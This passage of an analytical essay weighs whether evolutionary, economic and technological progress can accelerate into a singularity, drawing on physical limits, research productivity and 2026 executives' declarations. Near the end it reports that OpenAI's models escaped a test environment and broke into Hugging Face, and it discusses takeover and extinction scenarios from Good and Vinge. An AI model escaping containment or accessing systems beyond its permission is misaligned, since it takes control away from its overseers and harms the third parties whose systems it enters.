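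In *Human Chauvinism*, a review of Gould's book for the journal *Evolution*, Richard Dawkins (1997) agreed that evolution doesn't aim at humans, but thought Gould had made his task too easy by measuring progress by complexity. Dawkins proposed calling a lineage progressive if it becomes better and better suited to its way of life by accumulating features that work together. An eye, for example, can begin as a patch of light-sensitive cells, become a cup that shows where light comes from, and then acquire a lens that forms a sharp image. Each step is useful only because of the ones before it, so a drunkard's walk, in which each step ignores the previous ones, could not build an eye. Sterelny, in *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, notes that both men thought large random changes were almost always disastrous, and that adaptations therefore normally arise through a long series of small ones.

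The two arguments are compatible. Gould wrote about the whole of life and Dawkins about single lineages, which can improve for millions of years while most organisms remain bacteria. Dawkins also suggested that some innovations, such as sex and bodies built from repeated segments, may have made later evolution more productive. This partly supports Kurzweil's idea that evolution improves its own methods. It doesn't support his picture of one long climb toward intelligence, because a lineage can also become better suited to its way of life by losing complex organs, as tapeworms did when they lost their gut.

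In *The Idea of History*, the philosopher R. G. Collingwood questioned what entitles us to call a bird an improvement on the archaeopteryx, its possible ancestor. He thought a bird was something different, not a better archaeopteryx. Similarly, *Evolution or Progress*, in Philosophy Now, points out that evolution doesn't go into reverse when a lineage returns to the sea, as the land mammals that whales descend from did.

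Better adaptation need not make animals' lives better either. If cheetahs and gazelles both become faster, the gazelles are no safer and the cheetahs no better fed. Amartya Sen (1992), in *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, therefore proposed judging progress by the quality of the lives that creatures can lead, instead of by how advanced the species is.

Gould's argument weakens the biological half of Kurzweil's milestone chart, which moves from the first cells to mammals to humans and so follows only the lineage that became most complex. It doesn't weaken the technological half in the same way, because engineers try to make things work better and copy designs that do. Gould ended *Full House* by contrasting culture with natural evolution. He argued that technology can have a real upward drive because people pass on what they have learned and separate cultures can combine their inventions.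 He added that this was progress only in a technological sense, whether or not it did people any good.

### Evidence that life has improved

Whether technology has done people good is partly a question of evidence, and the evidence that it has is strong. According to figures collected by Our World in Data, more than 40 percent of the world's children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with fewer than 4 percent in 2023. About 12 percent of adults could read and write in 1820, compared with about 87 percent today. Roughly three-quarters of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with about a tenth now. The early figures are rough, especially those for poverty, because many families grew their own food and earned little money. But the changes are too large for such errors to explain.

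Von Wright would reply that calling these changes progress still requires a value judgement. It does, but people with very different values can share that judgement. A Catholic, a Buddhist and an atheist may disagree about what makes a life good and still agree, perhaps for different reasons, that it is better when fewer children die. Literacy is slightly more controversial, because some rulers and some parents have preferred that girls not learn to read, but it has wide support. Von Wright's argument shows that the figures can't establish progress by themselves, but people can still have a basis for calling these changes progress.

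It is harder to agree on whether the world has improved overall. The blog The Roots of Progress defends progress as good for human beings. It acknowledges that some critics judge progress by other standards, such as nature or God, but suggests that many of them value nature at least partly because people need it. That is probably true of many environmentalists, but not of someone who thinks animal suffering matters in itself. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them raised in factory farms. Someone who gives that suffering enough weight could accept every figure about human welfare and still conclude that the world has become worse.

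People also need an idea of progress to criticise what is happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that without one, we can't describe some changes as improvements to protect and others as declines to stop. A critic who says that technology has made life worse also relies on a standard of better and worse.

The welfare figures are much stronger evidence that technology has improved lives than that faster technological change improves them faster. Child mortality fell by nearly 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2015, but by only about 2 percent a year between 2015 and 2023, as AI began to advance very quickly. There is no reason to think that AI caused the slowdown. Children's survival has depended more on vaccines, clean water, and salt and sugar solutions for diarrhoea than on the latest inventions, and many of the children who still die live where war or poverty keeps these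 things from them. Delivering an old remedy to more children can therefore improve lives more than inventing a new one.

Kurzweil uses figures of this kind himself in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer* called "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", which covers literacy, sanitation, poverty and much else. He is right to present separate evidence of improvement instead of relying on curves of computing power. But literacy has already risen from 12 to 87 percent, so it can't double again. The longer lives and greater intelligence Kurzweil expects may improve life greatly, but past gains in literacy don't show by how much.

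### Versions that don't need improvement

The idea of an intelligence explosion doesn't require evolution to have any upward drive. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, complains that Gould claimed as his own an argument that the biologist George Williams had already won in 1966. Williams suggested that all organisms above a fairly low level of organisation may carry about the same amount of meaningful information in their genes. Yudkowsky accepts this and still takes an intelligence explosion seriously, because the explosion would start with machines that design machines, regardless of what evolution did before.

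Good's loop requires only that each machine be better than the last at designing machines. This could continue whether the results were wonderful or terrible. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat reports that in an autobiographical note from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He blamed international competition, which he thought would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. Good could change his mind about whether the explosion would be good for humanity without giving up his argument that it would happen.

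Vinge's horizon requires only minds that people can't predict, so reaching it need not be an improvement. His 1993 essay names the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. The growth equations don't measure whether change is good either, and von Foerster and his colleagues called the date in their equation "doomsday".

The objection therefore applies mainly to Kurzweil, and only to part of what he says. His law of accelerating returns is about change and capability, and it would still hold if people used the new capabilities to kill one another. Kurzweil knows this and has written at length about engineered viruses and self-replicating machines too small to see. He wants governments to spend much more on defences against them. He expects things to go well because he thinks people will build those defences in time, but growth in computing power, however fast, is not evidence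 that they will.

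## Whether any form of progress can continue without limit

A common objection to any version of the singularity is that nothing can grow forever in a finite world. That is almost certainly true, but "without limit" can mean several things. It can mean that a quantity has no bound and will eventually pass any given number, that its ceiling is so high that it can rise a millionfold before slowing down, or only that it won't stall within the next doubling or two.

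A finite world rules out only unbounded growth. Good's and Chalmers's arguments require machines to far surpass people, but progress can stop after that. Kurzweil, too, expects growth to level off long after 2045. To refute them, a critic has to show that growth will stall early, as Modis tried to do with his S-curve, and that takes evidence about the particular thing that is growing.

### Limits set by physics

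In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum rate at which one kilogram of matter could compute. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram has an energy of about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

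Lloyd warns that engineers may never build a computer that reaches these limits. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and he says its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform 10^40 operations a second.

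A leading AI chip today performs very roughly 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. Reaching the limit of 10^40 would take about 80 doublings, or 160 years at one doubling every two years, so exponential growth would reach even this remote limit within a few lifetimes. Computing capacity could still far exceed that of a human brain before then, since 10^40 is 5 × 10^23 times Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity.

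Growth in energy use meets a much lower one. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, assumes that energy use keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the average for the past century and amounts to a factor of ten every hundred years. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or nuclear fusion, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so the surface warms until the outflow matches the extra heat. Murphy's equation gives these results, if greenhouse gases stay as they are:

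| Year | Energy use in terawatts | Average surface temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 14 | 15.0 °C |
| 2100 | 140 | 15.1 °C |
| 2200 | 1,400 | 15.8 °C |
| 2300 | 14,000 | 22 °C |
| 2400 | 140,000 | 69 °C |
| about 2430 | 260,000 | 100 °C |

The heat would make almost no difference for two centuries, then leave the planet uninhabitable within the next two. Solar power wouldn't solve the problem, because in just over 400 years demand would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) used results from more detailed climate models and found that the Earth would become too hot for people about a century earlier than Murphy calculated. Murphy argues that energy growth must end within a few centuries, not that any of this will happen, and he thinks growth will probably end within decades.

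The heat limit lies at roughly 20,000 times present energy use, and faster growth reaches it sooner. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) applies a rate of 15 percent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. It finds that the Earth's surface would boil in 67 years, according to DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026). That figure holds only if all human energy use grows at AI's rate. AI accounts for a small part of the total, and if its demand alone grew by 15 percent a year, the surface would take more than a century to reach boiling point.

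*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against explosive growth, concludes that physical limits are very unlikely to block it this century because they are too far away. This is a good reason to think that explosive growth could start, but a weaker reason to think that it could last. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year and energy use rose in step, the Earth would reach the heat limit in about 38 years. Most people would count this as explosive growth, since the economy would by then be about 20,000 times its present size.

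Abbot and Malani point out that people could move industry into space, where its heat would do no harm. This would raise the ceiling enormously, but it couldn't sustain exponential growth forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within people's reach grows at most as the cube of the time since they set out. After 1,000 years, that volume grows by 0.3 percent a year, and after 10,000 years by 0.03 percent.

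### Whether value can grow without matter and energy

Economists often reply that GDP measures value, which isn't a physical quantity. An economy can grow by using energy more efficiently, or by making things that take little energy to produce. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets a play on one stage entertain millions of people instead of a few hundred.

Between 1965 and 2020, world population grew by 1.54 percent a year and income per person by 1.73 percent. Energy use grew by only 2.07 percent a year because, Abbot and Malani calculate, the value produced with each unit of energy rose by 1.2 percent a year. If that trend continued and population stayed constant, incomes could grow by 1.2 percent a year without any increase in energy use. They also built a model in which new ideas drive productivity. Depending on which plausible parameter values they chose, the heat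 limit stopped growth either within a few hundred years or not for at least a thousand.

Growth of 1.2 percent a year for a thousand years would require each unit of energy to yield about 150,000 times as much value as it does now. More efficient machines can supply only a little of that increase. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and that LED lamps could improve at most about threefold. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) argues that information technology may speed up such gains, but only until they saturate. Nearly all the growth would therefore have to come from things like better music, medical advice and software.

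Murphy thinks that endless economic growth without growth in physical goods would lead to an absurd result. If physical goods make up half of the economy when their output stops growing, and the economy keeps growing tenfold every century, they will make up 5 percent of it after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, even though nobody could live without them and their supply couldn't increase. One person could then buy all of them and raise the price. Murphy concludes that their prices must stop falling at some point, and that the whole economy must then stop growing.

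The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing to air. Air is vital and finite, yet it costs nothing and nobody tries to buy it all. Anyone who tried would drive up the price and probably lose money. Smith is right that a vital good can be cheap, but air is free because there is far more of it than people want to use. In Murphy's scenario, people have reached the limit of the food and energy supply, so the comparison doesn't show that either would become free.

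A better reply is that they don't need to. Suppose people always spend a quarter of their income on physical goods, whose output is constant, and three-quarters on everything else, whose output grows by 4 percent a year. A chained index then shows the economy growing by 3 percent a year. Food never becomes negligible, because its price rises relative to that of films and software. Measured in loaves of bread, the same economy never grows, because total income is always worth four times the physical output. Murphy's conclusion holds if physical goods are the unit, but not for real GDP as statisticians usually calculate it. Choosing between these measures is the index-number problem again, and physics can't settle it.

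Even so, growth in value may not be endless. Films and software have to be stored in matter, and Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in a litre of space can store about 10^31 bits. A finite amount of matter can therefore hold only a finite, though very large, number of different works. Smith expects growth to end because people may eventually have all they want, perhaps by learning to change their desires. He adds that when economists speak of long-term growth, they mean a few decades, so they don't need it to last 400 years.

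### When ideas get harder to find

Growth could stall long before it reached any physical limit, because people had already made the easy discoveries. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish caught are near the surface and bite readily, but those that remain are deeper and warier. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

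*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured this effect in several industries. Its most famous example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at the beginning.

Progress stayed steady because the industry increased its research by about 7 percent a year, which offset a fall of about 7 percent a year in what each researcher achieved. With only the research effort of 1971, chipmakers in 2014 would have needed 36 years for their next doubling. If they had expanded research faster, progress would have sped up even while each researcher achieved less.

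The number of human researchers can't keep growing at this rate, because it would eventually exceed the population. The number of AI researchers might, since better chips would let companies run more of them. Under Moore's law, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each one took roughly 14 percent more research than the last. At that rate, Solomonoff's programs would have 14 percent more work to do for each doubling but would run twice as fast, so each doubling would take 57 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, all the doublings together would take 4.7 years, compared with 4 years if ideas never got harder to find.

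Diminishing returns alone don't stop a feedback loop. Growth accelerates if each doubling of capability takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much. Drug research has no such loop, because a new drug doesn't usually produce more drug researchers.

The calculation leaves out the factories and experiments that chip research needs, which wouldn't speed up merely because the researchers did. Ord's work on generation time shows that any minimum time for a round of improvement would remove the infinity. The difficulty of finding new ideas may also rise faster than it did in the past.

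### Thorstad's objections

Diminishing returns are one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubting that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles. That is true, but research labour can also multiply over those cycles. He makes a stronger point about Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. The comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about whether gains would continue over many rounds.

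Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims, meaning claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. How far this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the explosion is supposed to be. Bostrom took seriously the possibility of an explosion within minutes, hours or days, a claim that would need very strong evidence. Chalmers allowed decades for each of his steps. Huge increases over decades are not unusual in computing, where the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022.

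Another objection is that bottlenecks limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process can become as fast as we like and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad first says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says it would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only the first claim, and researchers would have a strong incentive to find ways around the slow tenth.

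He then turns to physical constraints. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers answers that the limits may lie far above human level. There are good reasons to agree with him, since computers are free of several restrictions on the human brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, its cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and its size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

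Even if the physical limits on what matter can do are distant, a particular technology may never get near them. Ord lists several ceilings that could come earlier. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't win a game from a hopeless position. An intelligence explosion might stop at any of these ceilings, or earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Chalmers shows that machines have room to go far beyond us, but any of these obstacles could prevent them from doing so.

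Thorstad's final objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially, but performance improved by roughly equal steps. For chess and Go, this is only because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad, because the difficulty of predicting further ahead doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Small errors about today's weather keep multiplying, so each extra day of useful forecast requires shrinking them by a similar factor.

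This objection is convincing against forecasts that intelligence itself will increase a thousandfold or a billionfold, but less so against a feedback loop driven by the amount of research. Twice as much computing power can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer than before.

The difference matters for Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that a constant effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly the rate that Moore's law and better software have produced. Recalcitrance must then halve with every doubling. If the system starts to supply the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes hyperbolic.

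Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. The effort did rise, but his conclusion is wrong. By 2014 the industry was adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip every two years as in 1971, with eighteen times the effort, so each extra transistor took far less effort than before. Correcting Bostrom's model for the rising effort lowers the exponent r in the equation dA/dt = kA^r from 2 to about 1.8, and the model still reaches infinity in finite time. The main problem with Bostrom's argument is that he treats hardware capacity as if it were intelligence.

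### Whether compute, experiments or data would hold AI back

Chips take years to design and their factories take years to build, so researchers have recently asked whether AI could improve quickly through better software alone. They usually measure this improvement by efficiency, meaning how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can support.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), estimate how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Their middle estimate is 1.2, but they consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. The table shows what this range implies if AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and the first doubling takes one year.

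| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of total effort | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Years for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 10 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | about 18,000 |

Within the range Davidson and Houlden consider plausible, a thousandfold improvement could take less than three years or longer than recorded history. They assume software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches a limit. Taking these uncertainties together, they estimate a chance of about 60 percent that AI will make more than three years of progress in under one year, and about 20 percent that it will make more than ten. These estimates rest more on judgement than on measurement, because nobody has observed a loop in which AI does all the research.

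The main objection is that researchers also need computing power for experiments, because they test an idea by training a model with it. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power. Progress would then depend on how far researchers could substitute thought for experiments, for example by choosing experiments better, making them smaller or catching mistakes before running them.

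Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more labour can keep raising output even when computing power is fixed. If it is below 1, output soon reaches a limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas for the largest models, the estimate fell to roughly zero.

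If labour and computing power started out equally important, an elasticity of 2.6 would mean that a thousand times as much labour, with the same computing power, produced about 330 times as much research. With an elasticity of zero, the extra labour would produce no more research. Data from four companies aren't enough to show which estimate is right. The data also come from years when the researchers were human and their numbers grew far less than a thousandfold, so either estimate might be wrong for a company with millions of AI researchers.

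Electrical power can similarly limit progress. Jafari and colleagues show how to use a data centre's electricity supply, cooling and memory bandwidth to calculate upper bounds on how fast its AI can improve. If such a bound is fixed, capability can grow at most linearly. But the bound is hard to know in advance, because better software gets more out of the same electricity.

Data may be the hardest of these constraints to overcome by reasoning alone. Ord points out that existing training data contain little of some kinds of knowledge, especially knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on a particular setting. How quickly AI can collect new data also depends on the subject. A system can attempt a million proofs overnight and learn from every failure, but it may have to wait twenty years for patients to age before it can learn whether a treatment prevents dementia.

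## What would show that the singularity has happened

Between January and October 2026, several leading figures in technology said that the singularity had begun or was close. Checking such a claim requires an observation that would differ if the claim were false. Vinge, Kurzweil and Nordhaus had each proposed such observations years earlier.

### Signs proposed in advance

Vinge's 1993 essay lists symptoms of an approaching singularity. Other creative workers would have the same trouble imagining the future that science-fiction writers already had. Machines would take over increasingly skilled jobs, until "true technological unemployment" arrived. Radical ideas would catch on faster. Vinge thought the time this took had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The idea of the singularity would also become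 commonplace.

That last symptom has appeared, but people can talk a great deal about something that never happens. Ideas also spread faster, but the internet would have caused that without any superhuman mind. Mass unemployment among skilled workers would be better evidence, because earlier machines mostly moved people into other jobs. It hasn't happened so far. FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' markets blog, judged in its August 2026 newsletter *the silicon god delusion* that AI's effects on productivity and employment were barely visible.

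Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity was coming. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. There would be some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". The number of transistors on a chip kept rising for decades, so the predicted halt in hardware progress did not happen. This removes one reason to doubt that a singularity is coming, but it doesn't show that one is. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

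Kurzweil's dates are easier to check. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each question the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. They agreed the rules in advance, so they should be able to settle the bet. But passing would show only that the machine could hold a human conversation, which is not a singularity in any of the four senses.

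The singularity Kurzweil predicts for 2045 is harder to check. Gary Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* quotes Kurzweil telling Time that people would merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces. Doctors could count the interfaces, but nobody could measure the billionfold rise in intelligence he also expects.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth of 20 percent a year. In his model, people produce goods with labour and information capital, meaning computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income as it gets cheaper, and growth speeds up.

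Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* gives the assumptions of a typical run. The number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Let s be capital's share of income. Output then grows by s times the sum of that 10 percent and the growth of the capital stock. If the capital stock grows as fast as output, the growth rate is

10% × s/(1 − s)

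This gives 4.3 percent when capital receives 30 percent of income, 10 percent when it receives half, and 20 percent when it receives two-thirds. Hanson points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. An economic singularity therefore needs neither accelerating technology nor machines that design better machines.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with American data.

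| If the singularity is near | What Nordhaus found |
| --- | --- |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Its growth had slowed |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent | It was rising slowly |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | It had shrunk slightly relative to output |
| Information makes up more and more of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
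| Wages grow faster and faster | Their growth had slowed |

By Hanson's count, four of the six results had the opposite sign from the one predicted. The other two, capital's share and information's share, were moving as predicted, but so slowly that they would take a century or more. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Nordhaus concluded overall that there would be no singularity before 2100.

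Nordhaus also looked at what consumers buy. If they spend a growing share of their budget on information goods as these get cheaper, the fastest-improving part of the economy comes to dominate it. If they don't, services such as haircuts take up more and more of total spending and slow growth. He found little sign of a shift toward information goods.

These are good tests of whether the economy was already speeding up, but they can't show much about whether it could do so suddenly. A slow rise in capital's share over several decades is weak evidence of what would happen in the first year after machines learned to do research. The visible files in Nordhaus's published data and code date from 2014 to 2020, before the current wave of AI. One participant in the forum discussion accepted that the results counted against an early singularity, but still thought there was a meaningful probability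 of one.

Nordhaus's tests also conflict with Vinge's symptoms. With an elasticity of 1.25, wages in Nordhaus's model grow four-fifths as fast as output per worker, or 16 percent a year when output grows by 20 percent. Vinge expected machines to put people out of work. If output soared while wages collapsed, the economy would show one of Vinge's symptoms but fail one of Nordhaus's tests.

### The declarations of 2026

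Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, was the first of the six to declare a singularity. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying in January that "we have entered the singularity". On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was replying to a post about recent advances in AI. He did not explain what he meant in either quotation.

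Altman made his remark three days later on the podcast Relentless. He added that people were now "in the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the term as the point at which AI can improve itself, but this is the reporter's explanation, not Altman's. Altman had come closer to a definition in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* notes that Altman wrote there of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system rewriting its own code without help. If Altman had the intelligence explosion in mind in July, he probably meant its early stages.

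Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more careful in May, when he said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. He was claiming that the singularity is near, but it's unclear from these remarks which sense of the term he meant.

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote in a letter to investors dated 19 August that they had decided the singularity began on 1 January, though they called it a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" (Stripe, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the letter, and a spokesperson confirmed to reporters that it was genuine, according to Payments Dive. The founders distanced themselves from millenarian forecasts and explained that they "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the number of new firms, which fits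 the accelerating-change meaning of the term. They also wrote that the world was becoming harder to predict, which is a mild form of prediction horizon, and gave this as a reason for staying private.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest account in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October, and published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, which is again the accelerating-change meaning of the term. He also quoted Vinge on the runaway and on the failure of our models, and called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon". But he then forecast the effects of AI and recommended preparations for them, which nobody could do from beyond a strict prediction horizon.

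Clark claimed "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun, mainly that AI had written much of Anthropic's code and contributed to some important results in mathematics and biology. He described these results as the first signs that AI "may be capable" of science at the frontier, and he expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". Much of the singularity as he defined it was therefore still a forecast.

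### The replies

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, complained that none of the executives had defined the term, which was a fair complaint when he made it, shortly after Altman's remark. He went through several definitions and concluded that AI met none of them. He tested Good's definition using ten tasks from a bet he had made about AI, and judged that current systems could do no more than two. Another definition requires technology to have escaped human control, and he argued that it hasn't, because people can still switch it off.

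Riemer and Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, disagreed with him about the word. They held that "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they took from Vinge. On this definition, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, begins to improve itself and sets off an acceleration that people can no longer predict or control. The definition combines three of the four senses, so one part could come true without the others. If Riemer and Peter are right that it makes no sense to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent, nobody could ever establish that the first part had come true.

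The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Business Insider that the threshold had not been met, and doubted that Altman believed it had. He pointed out that Altman had recently expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He is right if the term means an intelligence explosion, which requires machines to cause the progress, but in Kurzweil's sense sufficiently rapid progress is a singularity.

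Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but suggested that people might cross into the singularity without knowing it. He compared this to a traveller falling into a black hole. According to The Week, he said the traveller would "glide over the hole's event horizon" and everything would still seem the same, but there would be no way back.

A person could cross the horizon of a black hole without noticing, at least if the black hole were very large. The horizon's position depends on what happens later, so no measurement made on the spot can detect it. The comparison supports the claim that people may pass the last moment at which they could have prevented a technological change and realise it only years afterward. It doesn't support the view that every kind of singularity could go unnoticed, since people would notice an economy growing by 20 percent a year.

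Several of the replies concerned the incident in July when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barrat, whose book reported Good's later pessimism, agreed with Altman and cited the break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". The analyst Brian Jackson told Fortune that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which it had not done. But Good's loop requires neither. It begins when people tell a machine to design a better machine and it does so, even if the machine has no goals of its own and people can turn it off at any time. The break-in is important evidence about safety, but it doesn't show whether progress in AI is producing further progress.

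### Whether change has sped up

Stripe reported that its net revenue rose 41 percent and its free cash flow 43 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Kahn obtained further figures from the company in November. New sign-ups were up 50 percent, the largest jump in the company's history. The number of firms incorporating through Atlas, its incorporation service, had more than doubled. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median business from the 2025 group had at the same stage.

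All of these are Stripe's own figures, and some of the growth may come from firms that would otherwise have used a competitor. Stripe's founders mentioned that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. As an outside check, Kahn also reports a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of Census Bureau data, which found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. So something has changed, but less than Stripe's figures alone would suggest. FT Alphaville wondered whether the new founders had any customers, and the later figure for median earnings suggests that many of Stripe's do.

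A single jump is also different from an acceleration. Suppose sign-ups normally grow by 20 percent a year but grow by 50 percent in 2026. If growth returns to 20 percent in 2027, the company will have a quarter more sign-ups than it would have had otherwise, but growth will not be accelerating. If growth rises to 80 percent instead, it will be. The figures for 2026 are the same in both cases, so nobody could have told in August whether a jump or an acceleration had started on 1 January.

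The change is more dramatic in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased AI model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn notes that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs. Progress in mathematics arguably already meets Clark's definition of a pace that people struggle to match. But mathematicians have long been unable to read everything their colleagues publish, so a better measure would be how many important results they can verify and use each year.

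If other fields followed, the effect should eventually appear in economic data. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) describes the scenarios that Anthropic's economists modelled for Clark's lecture. In the scenario without any extra effect from AI, American GDP reaches $33.5 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices.

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 | Difference from the baseline |
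| --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, annual growth reaches about 15 percent around 2030, still below Nordhaus's threshold. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark presented this scenario in his lecture as "singularity-esque". He therefore announced that the singularity had arrived but used a form of the same word for an extreme case that might not happen. In the modest scenario, the economy grows about 2.3 percent a year instead of 2 percent. An ordinary recession or recovery could hide that difference for years, so weak economic data can't yet rule out a real effect.

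### How much AI research machines do

An intelligence explosion can be tested more specifically, because it requires AI to do the work that produces better AI. Anthropic has published the most figures on this, all about its own systems. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led less than 1 percent of its AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Clark reported that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

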